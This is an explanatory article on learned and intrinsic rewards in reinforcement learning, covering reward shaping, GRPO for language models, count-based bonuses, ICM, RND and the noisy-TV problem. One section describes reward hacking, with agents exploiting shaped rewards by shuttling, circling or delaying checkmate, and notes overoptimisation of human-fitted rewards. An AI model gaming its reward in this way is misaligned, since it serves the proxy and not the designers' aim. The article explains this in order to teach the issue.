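# Learned reward signals in reinforcement learning: novelty bonuses, rewards learned from experience, and rewards fitted to human data

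## What is a reward signal, and why learn one instead of writing it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make decisions that increase a number called the reward, without being shown the right move. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a reward, which is very often zero. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's behaviour so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Researchers have applied the method to board games, robots and, more recently, the training of language models.

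The environment determines what the agent can do and what follows from each action. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reward, by contrast, has to come from a designer, often working from nothing more precise than a description of the goal. A rule that rewards only success is easy to write but can be nearly impossible to learn from. Rewarding partial progress gives the agent more to go on, but may teach it the wrong thing. These problems are why researchers want to produce the reward automatically.

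### States, policies and returns

Picture a robot in a corridor of ten cells. It starts in cell 1 and the goal is cell 10. The *state*, s, describes the situation at one moment: here, the number of the cell. The *action*, a, is what the robot does next, one step left or one step right (a step left from cell 1 hits the wall and leaves it where it was). The *policy*, π, is the rule by which it chooses, and it gives a probability for each action in each state:

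π(a | s)

An untrained robot might have π(right | s) = 0.5 in every cell. The reward, r, is 1 for the step that enters cell 10, which ends the attempt (an *episode*), and 0 for every other step. The *return* adds up the rewards from time t onwards, shrinking later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight to the goal collects its 1 on the ninth step, so its return from the start is 0.9⁸, about 0.43. Stepping back and forth once along the way lowers the return to 0.35. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) uses a five-state version of this example to show how strongly γ affects which actions are best. At γ = 0, only a robot right next to the goal has any reason to prefer one direction. At γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce the return, so left is as good as right provided the robot arrives eventually. At γ = 0.9, the shortest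 route has the highest return.

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from following a given policy from that state. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The *advantage* of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

In anything bigger than a corridor the policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and a common way to train it is the policy-gradient update. After an episode the algorithm sets

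θ ← θ + α Σₜ Gₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

Moving θ in the direction of the gradient term makes the action just taken more probable. The return Gₜ and the small step size α scale that move. Most algorithms subtract a baseline from Gₜ, typically an estimate of V(sₜ), so that only actions that did better than expected become more probable.

If an episode ends before the untrained robot reaches cell 10 of the corridor, every Gₜ is zero, so the plain update is zero and the robot learns nothing. The goal is nine steps away, but a robot stepping at random needs 90 steps on average to reach it. If episodes were cut off after nine steps, only one in 512 would succeed on average. Even when an episode succeeds, the plain update also reinforces steps away from the goal. An episode that arrives in 29 steps without touching the wall contains 19 steps right and 10 steps left, and the update makes all 29 more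 likely.

If each step left dropped the robot all the way back to cell 1, the average would rise to 1,022 steps and roughly double with every cell added. More generally, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) notes that a learner whose initial estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal even once. Researchers call a reward that comes only at the goal *sparse*. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives a real-world example, a robot arm that registers success only after a whole sequence of reaching, grasping and placing.

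### A bonus the agent can collect without arriving

The obvious remedy is to reward progress. The 1 at the goal is the *extrinsic reward*. It defines the task, and the designer judges success by it. An *intrinsic reward* is an extra reward that the learning system computes to help the agent, without defining the task. Yu and colleagues give the usual way of combining them as a weighted sum, λ times the intrinsic reward plus (1 − λ) times the extrinsic one. When the extra term expresses someone's idea of progress, this is called *reward shaping*. The agent trains on R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the added term, but the designer still scores it on R alone.

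Rewarding the robot with 0.5 for every step to the right gives it feedback from its first move, and it soon walks towards the goal. But the best policy under this new reward never enters the goal, cell 10. From cell 9, entering the goal gives a reward of 1.5 and ends the episode. The robot can instead step back to cell 8 without penalty, step forward again for another 0.5, and repeat this forever. At γ = 0.9, this loop is worth 2.37. Any bonus above about 0.27 has the same effect.

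In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm set out to train an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). It earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

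Other bonuses that look helpful have the same weakness. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that gets a small reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chess agent that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus "breadcrumbs" of 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for the queen. The agent gets more reward if it delays checkmate to capture the queen first.

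### Potential-based shaping

The trouble with the corridor bonus is that it pays for going forward and charges nothing for going back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general repair. Assign every state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and for each move from s to s′ add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem: whatever Φ is, every policy that is optimal with the added reward is optimal without it, and the other way round.

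On the corridor, suppose Φ rises by 0.1 per cell, from 0 in cell 1 to 0.8 in cell 9, and is 0 at the goal, where the episode ends. The first step forward gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.09, so the robot still gets immediate feedback. But stepping back from cell 2 to cell 1 gives −0.10, which is discounted to −0.09, so the total reward for the round trip is zero. Going from cell 8 to cell 9 and back gives a total of −0.13.

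The reason is visible when one adds up the shaping rewards over a whole episode:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves only −Φ(s₀) and the discounted potential of the final state, which is zero by design. (If the episode never ends, discounting shrinks that last term to zero.) The remainder depends only on where the robot started, so the robot's actions can't change it and it can't affect which action is best. Here Φ is zero in cell 1, so each route's total is the same as before, but the robot gets feedback sooner.

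| Reward | Return for walking straight to the goal | Return for walking to cell 9, then shuttling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal only | 0.43 | 0 |
| Plus 0.5 per step right | 3.49 | 3.87 |
| Plus potential-based shaping | 0.43 | 0 |

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares potential-based reward shaping to potentials in physics. A hiker who returns to the starting point has gained no net height, however long the walk. Klassen adds that shaping subtracts the potential Φ from the value V of every policy, not only the optimal one, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

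Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that adding a reward of any other form may make a worse policy look best unless the designer can assume something further about the environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, from 2022, extended the theorem by characterising all the reward changes that leave optimal policies the same.

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but a poor potential can still make that policy slow to find. Wiewiora showed that for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of Q(s, a), this shaping is equivalent to adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates and leaving the reward unchanged. A potential is therefore an initial guess at how good each state is. If the guess is perfect, every correct step in the corridor earns a shaped reward of zero and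 every wrong step brings an immediate loss, such as 0.19 for turning back at cell 9.

Somebody also has to make the guess. Ng and colleagues tested one guess on a grid where an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8, which gives roughly the number of steps left, and used the negative of that as the potential. To write this formula, a person must already know where the goal is and how often moves succeed.

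### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The reward an agent optimises is a *proxy reward*, as distinct from what the designer wants. *Reward hacking* is raising the proxy through behaviour that does not serve the designer's aim. The shuttling robot is a clear example because its proxy return is the highest available but its task return is zero. The learning algorithm worked correctly, finding the best policy for the proxy reward, and a stronger algorithm would have found it faster. Rewards fitted to human judgements have a gradual version of the problem, called *overoptimisation*, in which true performance at first rises with the proxy, then falls as the proxy keeps rising.

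The *reward hypothesis*, which Abel and Herrmann trace to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Their lecture also gives a goal that is hard to express this way, "always go in the same direction". On a circular track, the robot may always go left or always go right, but it may not mix the two. However careful the designer, a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express this goal. To make both acceptable policies optimal, it must make left and right equally good in every cell, and then every mixture is optimal too. More often, the difficulty is detecting whether the goal has been met. Murphy gives the example of the instruction "shear the sheep to obtain wool" in the video game Minecraft, where a single state of the game may not reveal whether the agent has done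 it.

### Language models as policies

A language model fits the same scheme easily. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) set out the correspondence in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, a word or fragment of a word, and the policy is the model itself, which already assigns a probability to every possible next token. The environment only appends the chosen token to the text, which produces the new state. An episode is one complete answer.

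The typical reward is as sparse as the corridor's, with zero for every token until the last and then a single score for the whole answer. The space is far larger, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens. Training is feasible because the model has already learned from a great deal of text, so some of its answers to a reasonable question will be right, and it doesn't have to start from random steps.

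For some tasks, a program can compute the score by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running the model's code against a set of tests. This is called a *verifiable reward*, and it does not have to be learned from data. No such program exists for a request such as "explain this diagnosis kindly", so developers usually train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how good people (or another AI system) would judge an answer to be.

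Either kind of score can feed a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. Each answer i receives a reward rᵢ, and its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are correct and score 1 while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then applies a policy-gradient update, using each answer's advantage for every token in that answer. The group average is the baseline, so there is no need to train a second network to estimate V. GRPO also limits how far one update can shift the probabilities, and many versions add a *KL penalty*,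 which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward, like the robot that never reaches cell 10. The same happens if all eight are right.

### Where a learned reward gets its information

One source of learned reward is the agent's own visit history. A *novelty bonus* gives a larger reward for states the agent has rarely visited. Some methods count visits. Others, as Yu and colleagues describe, train a network to predict what will happen next and use its error as the bonus, on the reasoning that familiar things are easy to predict. In the corridor, cell 2 gives a high bonus at first. That bonus shrinks with repeated visits while cell 3's is still high, so the robot moves along the corridor without being told where the goal is. The bonus thus helps with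 exploration, which means finding the extrinsic reward in the first place. The classical shaping guarantee doesn't apply to this bonus, because the bonus shrinks as the agent learns and the guarantee, as Bahrpeyma stresses, covers potentials that stay fixed.

A reward can also be tuned by its effect on later learning. An *inner loop* trains a policy under a candidate reward, and an *outer loop* adjusts the candidate based on how much extrinsic reward that policy earns. Murphy describes a scheme in which a learned weight turns a hand-written shaping term up or down in each state according to performance on the original task. In the corridor, the outer loop might start with a reward of 0.5 per step right and lower it after robots trained on it never arrive. The designer already has an extrinsic reward that measures success correctly and wants one that speeds up learning.

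The last source of reward is people, who are needed when nobody can write down the extrinsic reward. They may demonstrate the task, point to a goal state, or say which of two attempts is better, and an algorithm fits a reward to what they did or said. This addresses the problem of specification, which is putting the aim into numerical form. A novelty bonus or a tuned shaping term is normally added to a task reward, which the designer can still use to score the finished agent. But a reward fitted to human data usually replaces the task reward, so the designer can only find out whether it was right by asking people again.

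## How does a novelty bonus make an agent explore?

The simplest novelty bonus needs only a tally of where the agent has been. Each time the agent enters a state s, it adds one to a count N(s) and receives, on top of any task reward,

bonus = β / √N(s)

The constant β sets how much novelty counts relative to the task reward. With β = 1, the first visit to a state gives a bonus of 1, the fourth gives 0.5 and the hundredth gives 0.1. These differences draw the robot along the ten-cell corridor towards cells it has not yet entered.

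### Why the bonus shrinks with the square root

After an agent has tried an action n times, the average reward it has observed may differ from the action's true mean reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the true mean is within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of the observed average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, this margin is about 1.36/√n, or 0.68 after four tries and 0.14 after a hundred. A bonus of β/√n shrinks at the same rate as this margin.

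*An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) uses a row of slot machines to explain why an agent should add such a margin to its estimates. The player always pulls the arm whose average payoff could plausibly be highest. Each pull is useful because the arm must be close to the best one if its plausible range is narrow, and pulling it narrows the range if it is wide.

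Their algorithm MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus) extends the idea to tasks with many states. It estimates the value of each action by solving

Q̃(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T̂(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q̃(s′, a′) + β / √n(s, a)

Here R̂ is the average reward that action a has given in state s, T̂ is the fraction of times the action led to each next state s′, and n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried it there. A state's value depends on the values of the states that follow, so a rarely tried action at the far end of a maze raises the estimated value of every step on the way there. The agent can then head for that action deliberately, which an agent moving at random cannot do.

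Strehl and Littman proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best one stays below a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). By contrast, if the robot that falls back to cell 1 after every wrong step moves at random, its waiting time roughly doubles with each extra cell. The theorem limits how fast the number of worse steps grows, but the bound can still be huge. For a related algorithm, Strehl and Littman's bound is about 2 × 10¹¹ steps for a ten-cell corridor with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, before constants and logarithms.

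A bonus of β/N shrinks too quickly. With β = 1, it drops to 0.01 after a hundred visits, well below the remaining uncertainty, so an agent may abandon a good action after some unlucky tries. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm whose bonus is at most β/N can offer this kind of guarantee.

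### Pseudo-counts for images

Visit counts are useful only if states recur, and video-game screens almost never do. Bellemare and colleagues worked with Atari 2600 games and shrank each frame to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, which still allows about 10¹⁵⁹³ different images. If an enemy stands one pixel further left than before, the frame is new and its count is zero, the same as for a frame showing a room the agent has never seen.

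They replaced the tally with a *density model*, a program that assigns a probability to every possible frame, given the frames so far. Let ρ be the probability of the current frame, and let ρ′ be its probability after the model has trained on that frame once more. If the model were an ordinary tally of n frames, N of them identical to this one, the two probabilities would be

ρ = N / n  and  ρ′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1)

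Bellemare and colleagues impose these two equations on any density model and treat N and n as unknowns. The first equation gives n = N/ρ. Substituting that into the second gives ρ′(N/ρ + 1) = N + 1, and solving for N gives the *pseudo-count*:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If a state has appeared 2 times in 100, then ρ = 0.02, and one more appearance makes ρ′ = 3/101, about 0.0297. The numerator is 0.0194 and the denominator is 0.0097, so N = 2, which matches the actual count.

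For real game frames, both probabilities are tiny, so 1 − ρ′ is almost 1 and the formula reduces to N ≈ 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1), which depends only on the relative increase in probability. If seeing a frame once more doubles its probability, the pseudo-count is about 1. A 1% increase gives a pseudo-count of about 100, and a hundredfold increase gives about 0.01.

The density model predicts each pixel from up to four of its neighbours and multiplies the predictions together. A frame showing a familiar room with an enemy in a slightly different place is therefore fairly probable and has a high pseudo-count, even if that exact frame has never appeared. Training on a frame must never make it less probable, because its pseudo-count would then be negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced this model with a neural network called PixelCNN and added that the model must learn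 more and more slowly over time. Otherwise, the increase from ρ to ρ′ and the resulting bonus would not shrink towards zero.

Bellemare and colleagues checked the estimate in *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken waited for 250,000 frames, walked upwards for 250,000, and then repeated the cycle. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly linearly with the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different positions each time. The pseudo-counts were inaccurate as counts. They were only a fraction of the true figures, which were about 140,000 visits to the starting position and 1,285 to the far side, and they were not in the same ratio. But the pseudo-count was still higher for the starting position, and a bonus mainly needs that order to be right.

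The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the frame's pseudo-count. It is 0.5 for a completely new frame, about 0.05 when N is 1, and 0.005 when N is 100.

### The first progress on Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test for these methods because random play makes almost no progress in it. The first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the agent must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. Most agents at the time scored close to zero.

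Bellemare and colleagues added their bonus to a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. After 50 million frames, the agent had seen 15 rooms, compared with two for the same agent without the bonus. The agent with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600.

The result depended heavily on the rest of the learning system. The DQN agent also blended the actual returns from play into its value estimates. When the researchers removed that feature, the agent still explored more than an agent without a bonus, but its performance soon deteriorated. With A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm, the bonus raised the average score after 200 million frames only from 0.06 to 142.5. The score was low largely because each lost life was treated as the end of an episode. Without that rule, the agent averaged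 1,127.

The bonus helped in some games and hurt in others. A3C failed to learn in 15 of 60 games without the bonus and in 10 with it. But in *Up 'n Down*, where simple random exploration is enough to find a high-scoring policy, the bonus lowered the average score from 34,363 to 8,706. In a three-way comparison with DQN, plain A3C had the best score in 26 games and A3C with the bonus in 24. The results were more consistent with the theory about the square root, since after 200 million frames the 1/√N bonus did better across the 60 games than the 1/N bonus.

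### Curiosity as prediction error

The other kind of novelty bonus comes from prediction error. A *forward model* is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent trains this model on its own experience and receives the model's error as the bonus.

Predicting raw pixels makes a poor bonus, however. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent can go on collecting a bonus for watching them. (Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing static.) Their *Intrinsic Curiosity Module*, or ICM, makes its predictions about a learned summary of the screen instead:

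1. An encoder network turns the state s into a list of 288 numbers, φ(s), called its features.
2. An *inverse model* looks at φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁) and guesses which action aₜ the agent took between them.
3. A forward model takes φ(sₜ) and aₜ and produces a prediction φ̂(sₜ₊₁) of the next features.
4. The agent receives the bonus (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖², where η is a scaling factor and the double bars mean the length of the difference between the two lists.

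The inverse model's purpose is to shape the encoder. Moving leaves don't help it work out whether the agent turned left or right, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them, and the forward model makes no errors about what the encoder leaves out. Pathak and colleagues also wanted the features to cover things that can affect the agent but that it can't control, such as another driver's car. It is less clear why guessing the agent's own action would ensure that.

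The researchers tested ICM in a nine-room maze built in *VizDoom*, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*. The agent got a reward of 1 only for finding a vest, and an episode lasted at most 2,100 steps. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, A3C with ICM found it every time, while A3C alone never did. VIME, an earlier exploration method that rewards information gained about the environment, found it 46% of the time on average, but with a different learning algorithm. The agent never found the vest when random numbers replaced the ICM bonus, so an arbitrary extra reward was not enough. ICM still succeeded when the researchers replaced 40% of the picture with white noise, although a version that predicted pixels did poorly.

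When the agent started 350 steps from the goal, neither plain A3C nor the pixel version succeeded, but ICM reached a perfect score in 66% of runs. That figure is rough because each algorithm had only three runs.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent trained on the bonus alone. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest it learned this because an agent that dies early sees only the familiar opening of the level. The agent got no further than a pit 38% of the way through, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. It never saw anything beyond the pit, so it never received a bonus for crossing it.

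Training on the bonus could undo what the agent had learned. The policy from Level 1 covered an average distance of 319 on Level 3 without further training, but only 97.5 after further training there with the curiosity bonus. The agent had become stuck at a hard spot. Everything before that spot was already familiar, so there was almost no bonus left to learn from, and the policy slowly degraded.

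The choice of features mattered less than one might expect. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, 3D mazes and simulated robots. It compared ICM's features with raw pixels, features from an image-compression network and features from a random, untrained network. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that the random features typically worked as well as any others.

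### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues took the simplification further. Their method, *random network distillation* or RND, doesn't predict the next state at all. It uses two networks. The *target* f has random weights that never change, and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The *predictor* f̂ sees the same observation and tries to produce the same list. The squared difference is the bonus:

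bonus = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The agent trains the predictor to reduce this error on the observations it collects. Suppose, using lists of only two numbers, that the target turns a new room into (0.3, −1.2) and the predictor produces (0.1, −0.7). The bonus is 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29. After many visits, the predictor might produce (0.29, −1.18), which lowers the bonus to 0.0005. The target's numbers are arbitrary, but they are useful because the predictor can match them only for observations similar to those it has trained on. The target always gives the same answer for the same observation, so there is no random outcome to predict.

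A good enough predictor might learn to imitate the target on every input, and then no state would give a bonus. To test for this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit, and measured its error on unseen images of that other digit. The error fell steadily as the number of those examples rose, so the predictor wasn't copying the target everywhere. However, *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks of RND: the bonus eventually disappears as the predictor generalises, and the random network needs to be initialised properly.

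Getting RND to work on Atari also required deciding what happens to the bonus when the game ends. If "game over" cuts off all future bonuses, the agent has reason to avoid a risky jump towards an unexplored room, because failing would end its chance of earning them. Burda and colleagues therefore let the intrinsic return continue across episodes. They couldn't do the same with the game score, since an agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. So the agent learns two separate value estimates, V_E for the extrinsic return and V_I for the intrinsic return, and adds them.

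With two estimates, each kind of reward can also have its own discount factor. Rewards in *Montezuma's Revenge* can be hundreds of steps apart, and a reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value at γ = 0.999 but less than 1% at γ = 0.99. Raising the extrinsic factor to 0.999 greatly improved the scores, but raising the intrinsic one as well made them worse. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, having two estimates brought no benefit by itself when both returns ended with the episode.

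The system also has to normalise the bonus and the observations. Prediction errors vary greatly in size between games and during training, so it divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns. It rescales the observations and clips them to between −5 and 5 before they reach the two networks. The target network's weights are frozen and can't adapt to a particular game's brightness or contrast, so without rescaling, the network's output may hardly change from one frame to the next.

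An RND agent with no access to the game score found more than half the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one run found 21 of the 24. Burda and colleagues then combined the bonus with the score on six games known for hard exploration. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, and trained most agents on about 2 billion frames.

| Game | PPO, no bonus | PPO with RND | Average human |
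|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first method to beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and one run visited all of them, passed the first level and scored 17,500. With 1,024 copies of the game running in parallel, the mean score rose to 10,070.

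Part of the score came from the quantity of experience. PPO reached 2,497 with no bonus, because even a random agent picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of the first room once every few million. RND also used about twenty times as many frames as the pseudo-count agent needed to average 3,439. Results also varied a lot between runs. When the researchers repeated one experiment with ten random seeds instead of five, they found a large discrepancy, which they attributed to early choices such as whether the agent leaves the first room to the left or to the right.

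The bonus helped little with decisions whose rewards come much later. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The last room lies behind two locked doors, so the agent has to save two keys by passing up the immediate reward for opening other doors. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh that reward, and that the agent rarely stumbled on the solution.

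### Novelty within an episode

RND's bonus changes slowly, over many training updates, so an agent can leave a room, walk straight back in and get almost the same bonus again. Later in training, the bonus for familiar rooms has gone, and nothing draws the agent through them to the unexplored rooms beyond.

*Never Give Up* (2020) addresses both problems by adding a memory that covers a single episode. At each step the agent encodes what it sees, using an encoder trained with ICM's inverse model, and compares the result with everything it has stored since the episode began. The less the current state resembles the stored ones, the larger the *episodic* bonus. The agent then stores the current state, so the bonus for staying put drops at once. The agent multiplies the episodic bonus by a second factor, calculated from the RND error, that measures *lifelong* novelty.

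If a robot has crossed cells 1 to 5 of a corridor in a thousand earlier episodes, RND alone gives it almost no bonus there. With an episodic memory that is empty at the start of each episode, the cells ahead count as new again, so the robot earns a bonus for moving forward but not for turning back. If it has rarely been in cell 6, the lifelong factor makes the bonus there larger.

An agent that explores this persistently may never focus on scoring points. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021) describes how *Never Give Up* addresses this by training several policies at once, each giving the bonus a different weight. *Agent57* (2020) adds a *meta-controller* that learns during training which policy to run, from very exploratory to purely score-seeking. Agent57 was the first agent to score above the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set.

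Agent57 needed an enormous amount of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists its scores after 1 billion and 90 billion frames, alongside those of MEME, an agent that learns from less play. Ninety billion frames is about 47 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

| Game | Agent57, 1 billion frames | Agent57, 90 billion frames | MEME, 1 billion frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 3,094 | 252,890 | 83,683 |
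| Amidar | 330 | 28,671 | 14,369 |
| Bowling | 34 | 240 | 262 |
| Berzerk | 614 | 31,565 | 38,838 |

After a billion frames, Agent57 had learned little in these games, while MEME had already passed Agent57's final score in two of them. In *Bowling*, MEME passed Agent57's final score after 200 million frames.

*Go-Explore*, another method aimed at *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, returns to the edge of what it has explored without using a bonus. According to the 2021 survey, it stores interesting states, returns to one and explores at random from there. This assumes the agent can reliably return to a chosen state. Once it has found a solution, a second phase randomises the environment and trains a policy to imitate that solution, so that the policy still works when events differ from the original run.

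### Where these methods stand in 2025 and 2026

By 2022, Atari agents could already beat the human benchmark, and researchers were competing to reduce the amount of play this took. Recent work on novelty bonuses mostly refines the earlier ideas or applies them to other tasks. Murphy still gives exploration bonuses and RND their own sections in the December 2025 edition of his overview. Some researchers now compute RND errors on the internal features of language models.

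*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses an inconsistency in RND. The prediction error depends on both how often the agent has seen a state and how hard the random target is to imitate there, so two equally familiar states can get different bonuses. The new method draws a new target output from a normal distribution on each visit. This makes the bonus easier to analyse, because the average of n draws typically differs from the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n, the same rate as in the original count bonus. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent. According to the paper, this may not hold when one neural network produces them all, since similar states may then have similar distributions.

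Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026), in *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, combine two of the measures above. *Novelty* is how badly a network reconstructs the current image, and *surprise* is the error of a group of forward models in predicting the next state's features. The agent adds the two and uses the sum both as a bonus and to decide which past experiences to train on again. Yamani et al. report faster learning than existing methods on five simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole and making a cheetah-like robot run. The cheetah earns some reward even for stumbling forward a little, so tasks like that one mainly test whether the bonus speeds up learning. They are a much weaker test of whether the bonus can lead an agent to a reward it would otherwise never find.

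## When does a novelty bonus reward the wrong experience?

A forward model can predict badly for two reasons. The agent may have too little experience of a situation, in which case the error shrinks as it gathers more, or the outcome may be random, and then more experience doesn't help. A bonus based on prediction error does not distinguish between the two.

### Randomness that never becomes predictable

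Suppose a television shows one of two pictures at random each time the agent presses a button, and the encoder turns these pictures into the numbers 0 and 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so every press gives a squared error of 0.25, which is also the bonus. With γ = 0.99, pressing the button forever earns a discounted total of 25. A new room might give a bonus of 1 at first, but the bonus soon shrinks as the model learns what the room looks like.

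*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested such a television in a 3D maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. Before the television was added, PPO never found the goal without a bonus, but with a curiosity bonus it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The television came with an extra action that let the agent change the channel at random. This made learning much slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

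The television slowed learning even with ICM's features, which had worked well despite white noise in *VizDoom*. ICM's encoder keeps whatever helps to identify the agent's last action, including a new picture on the television, which shows that the agent has just changed the channel. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as giving the agent a remote control.

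The maze was artificial, and its designers had not seen the problem in their game experiments, but Burda and colleagues found it in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They used "sticky actions", meaning that the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. An agent rewarded for forward-model error ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary no model can predict whether one more step will take the agent across. This agent averaged 400 points, far below RND and also below PPO with no bonus.

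RND does better here because it doesn't predict which room comes next, and both rooms soon become familiar. For the same reason, the agent soon stops getting a bonus for watching a television that shows thirty fixed pictures, even in random order. But if the television shows fresh static, every picture is new to the agent, and the remaining bonus depends on how well the predictor generalises from one pattern of static to another.

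RND can also reward pointless risks. Once Burda and colleagues' agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the bonus high.

Another defence is to change the encoder. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) trains it to give successive frames similar features. Successive frames of static have nothing in common, so their features move towards an average that is easy to predict.

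### Learning progress and information gain

The oldest remedy for the noisy television dates from 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs*. It rewards *learning progress*, the amount by which the prediction improves:

bonus = error before training on the new observation − error after it

Once the model's prediction for the television with two pictures settles at 0.5, the error stays at 0.25, so the average bonus is zero. In a new room, the error falls as the model learns, so the agent receives a bonus until the error stops falling.

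*Information gain* applies the same idea to beliefs. The system keeps a probability p(w) for each possible way w that the world might work, and updates it to p′(w) after each observation. The bonus is

Σ p′(w) log₂ (p′(w) / p(w))

where the sum runs over all the possible worlds. Flipping a coin that is certainly fair changes none of these probabilities and gives no bonus, but flipping a coin that might be biased does.

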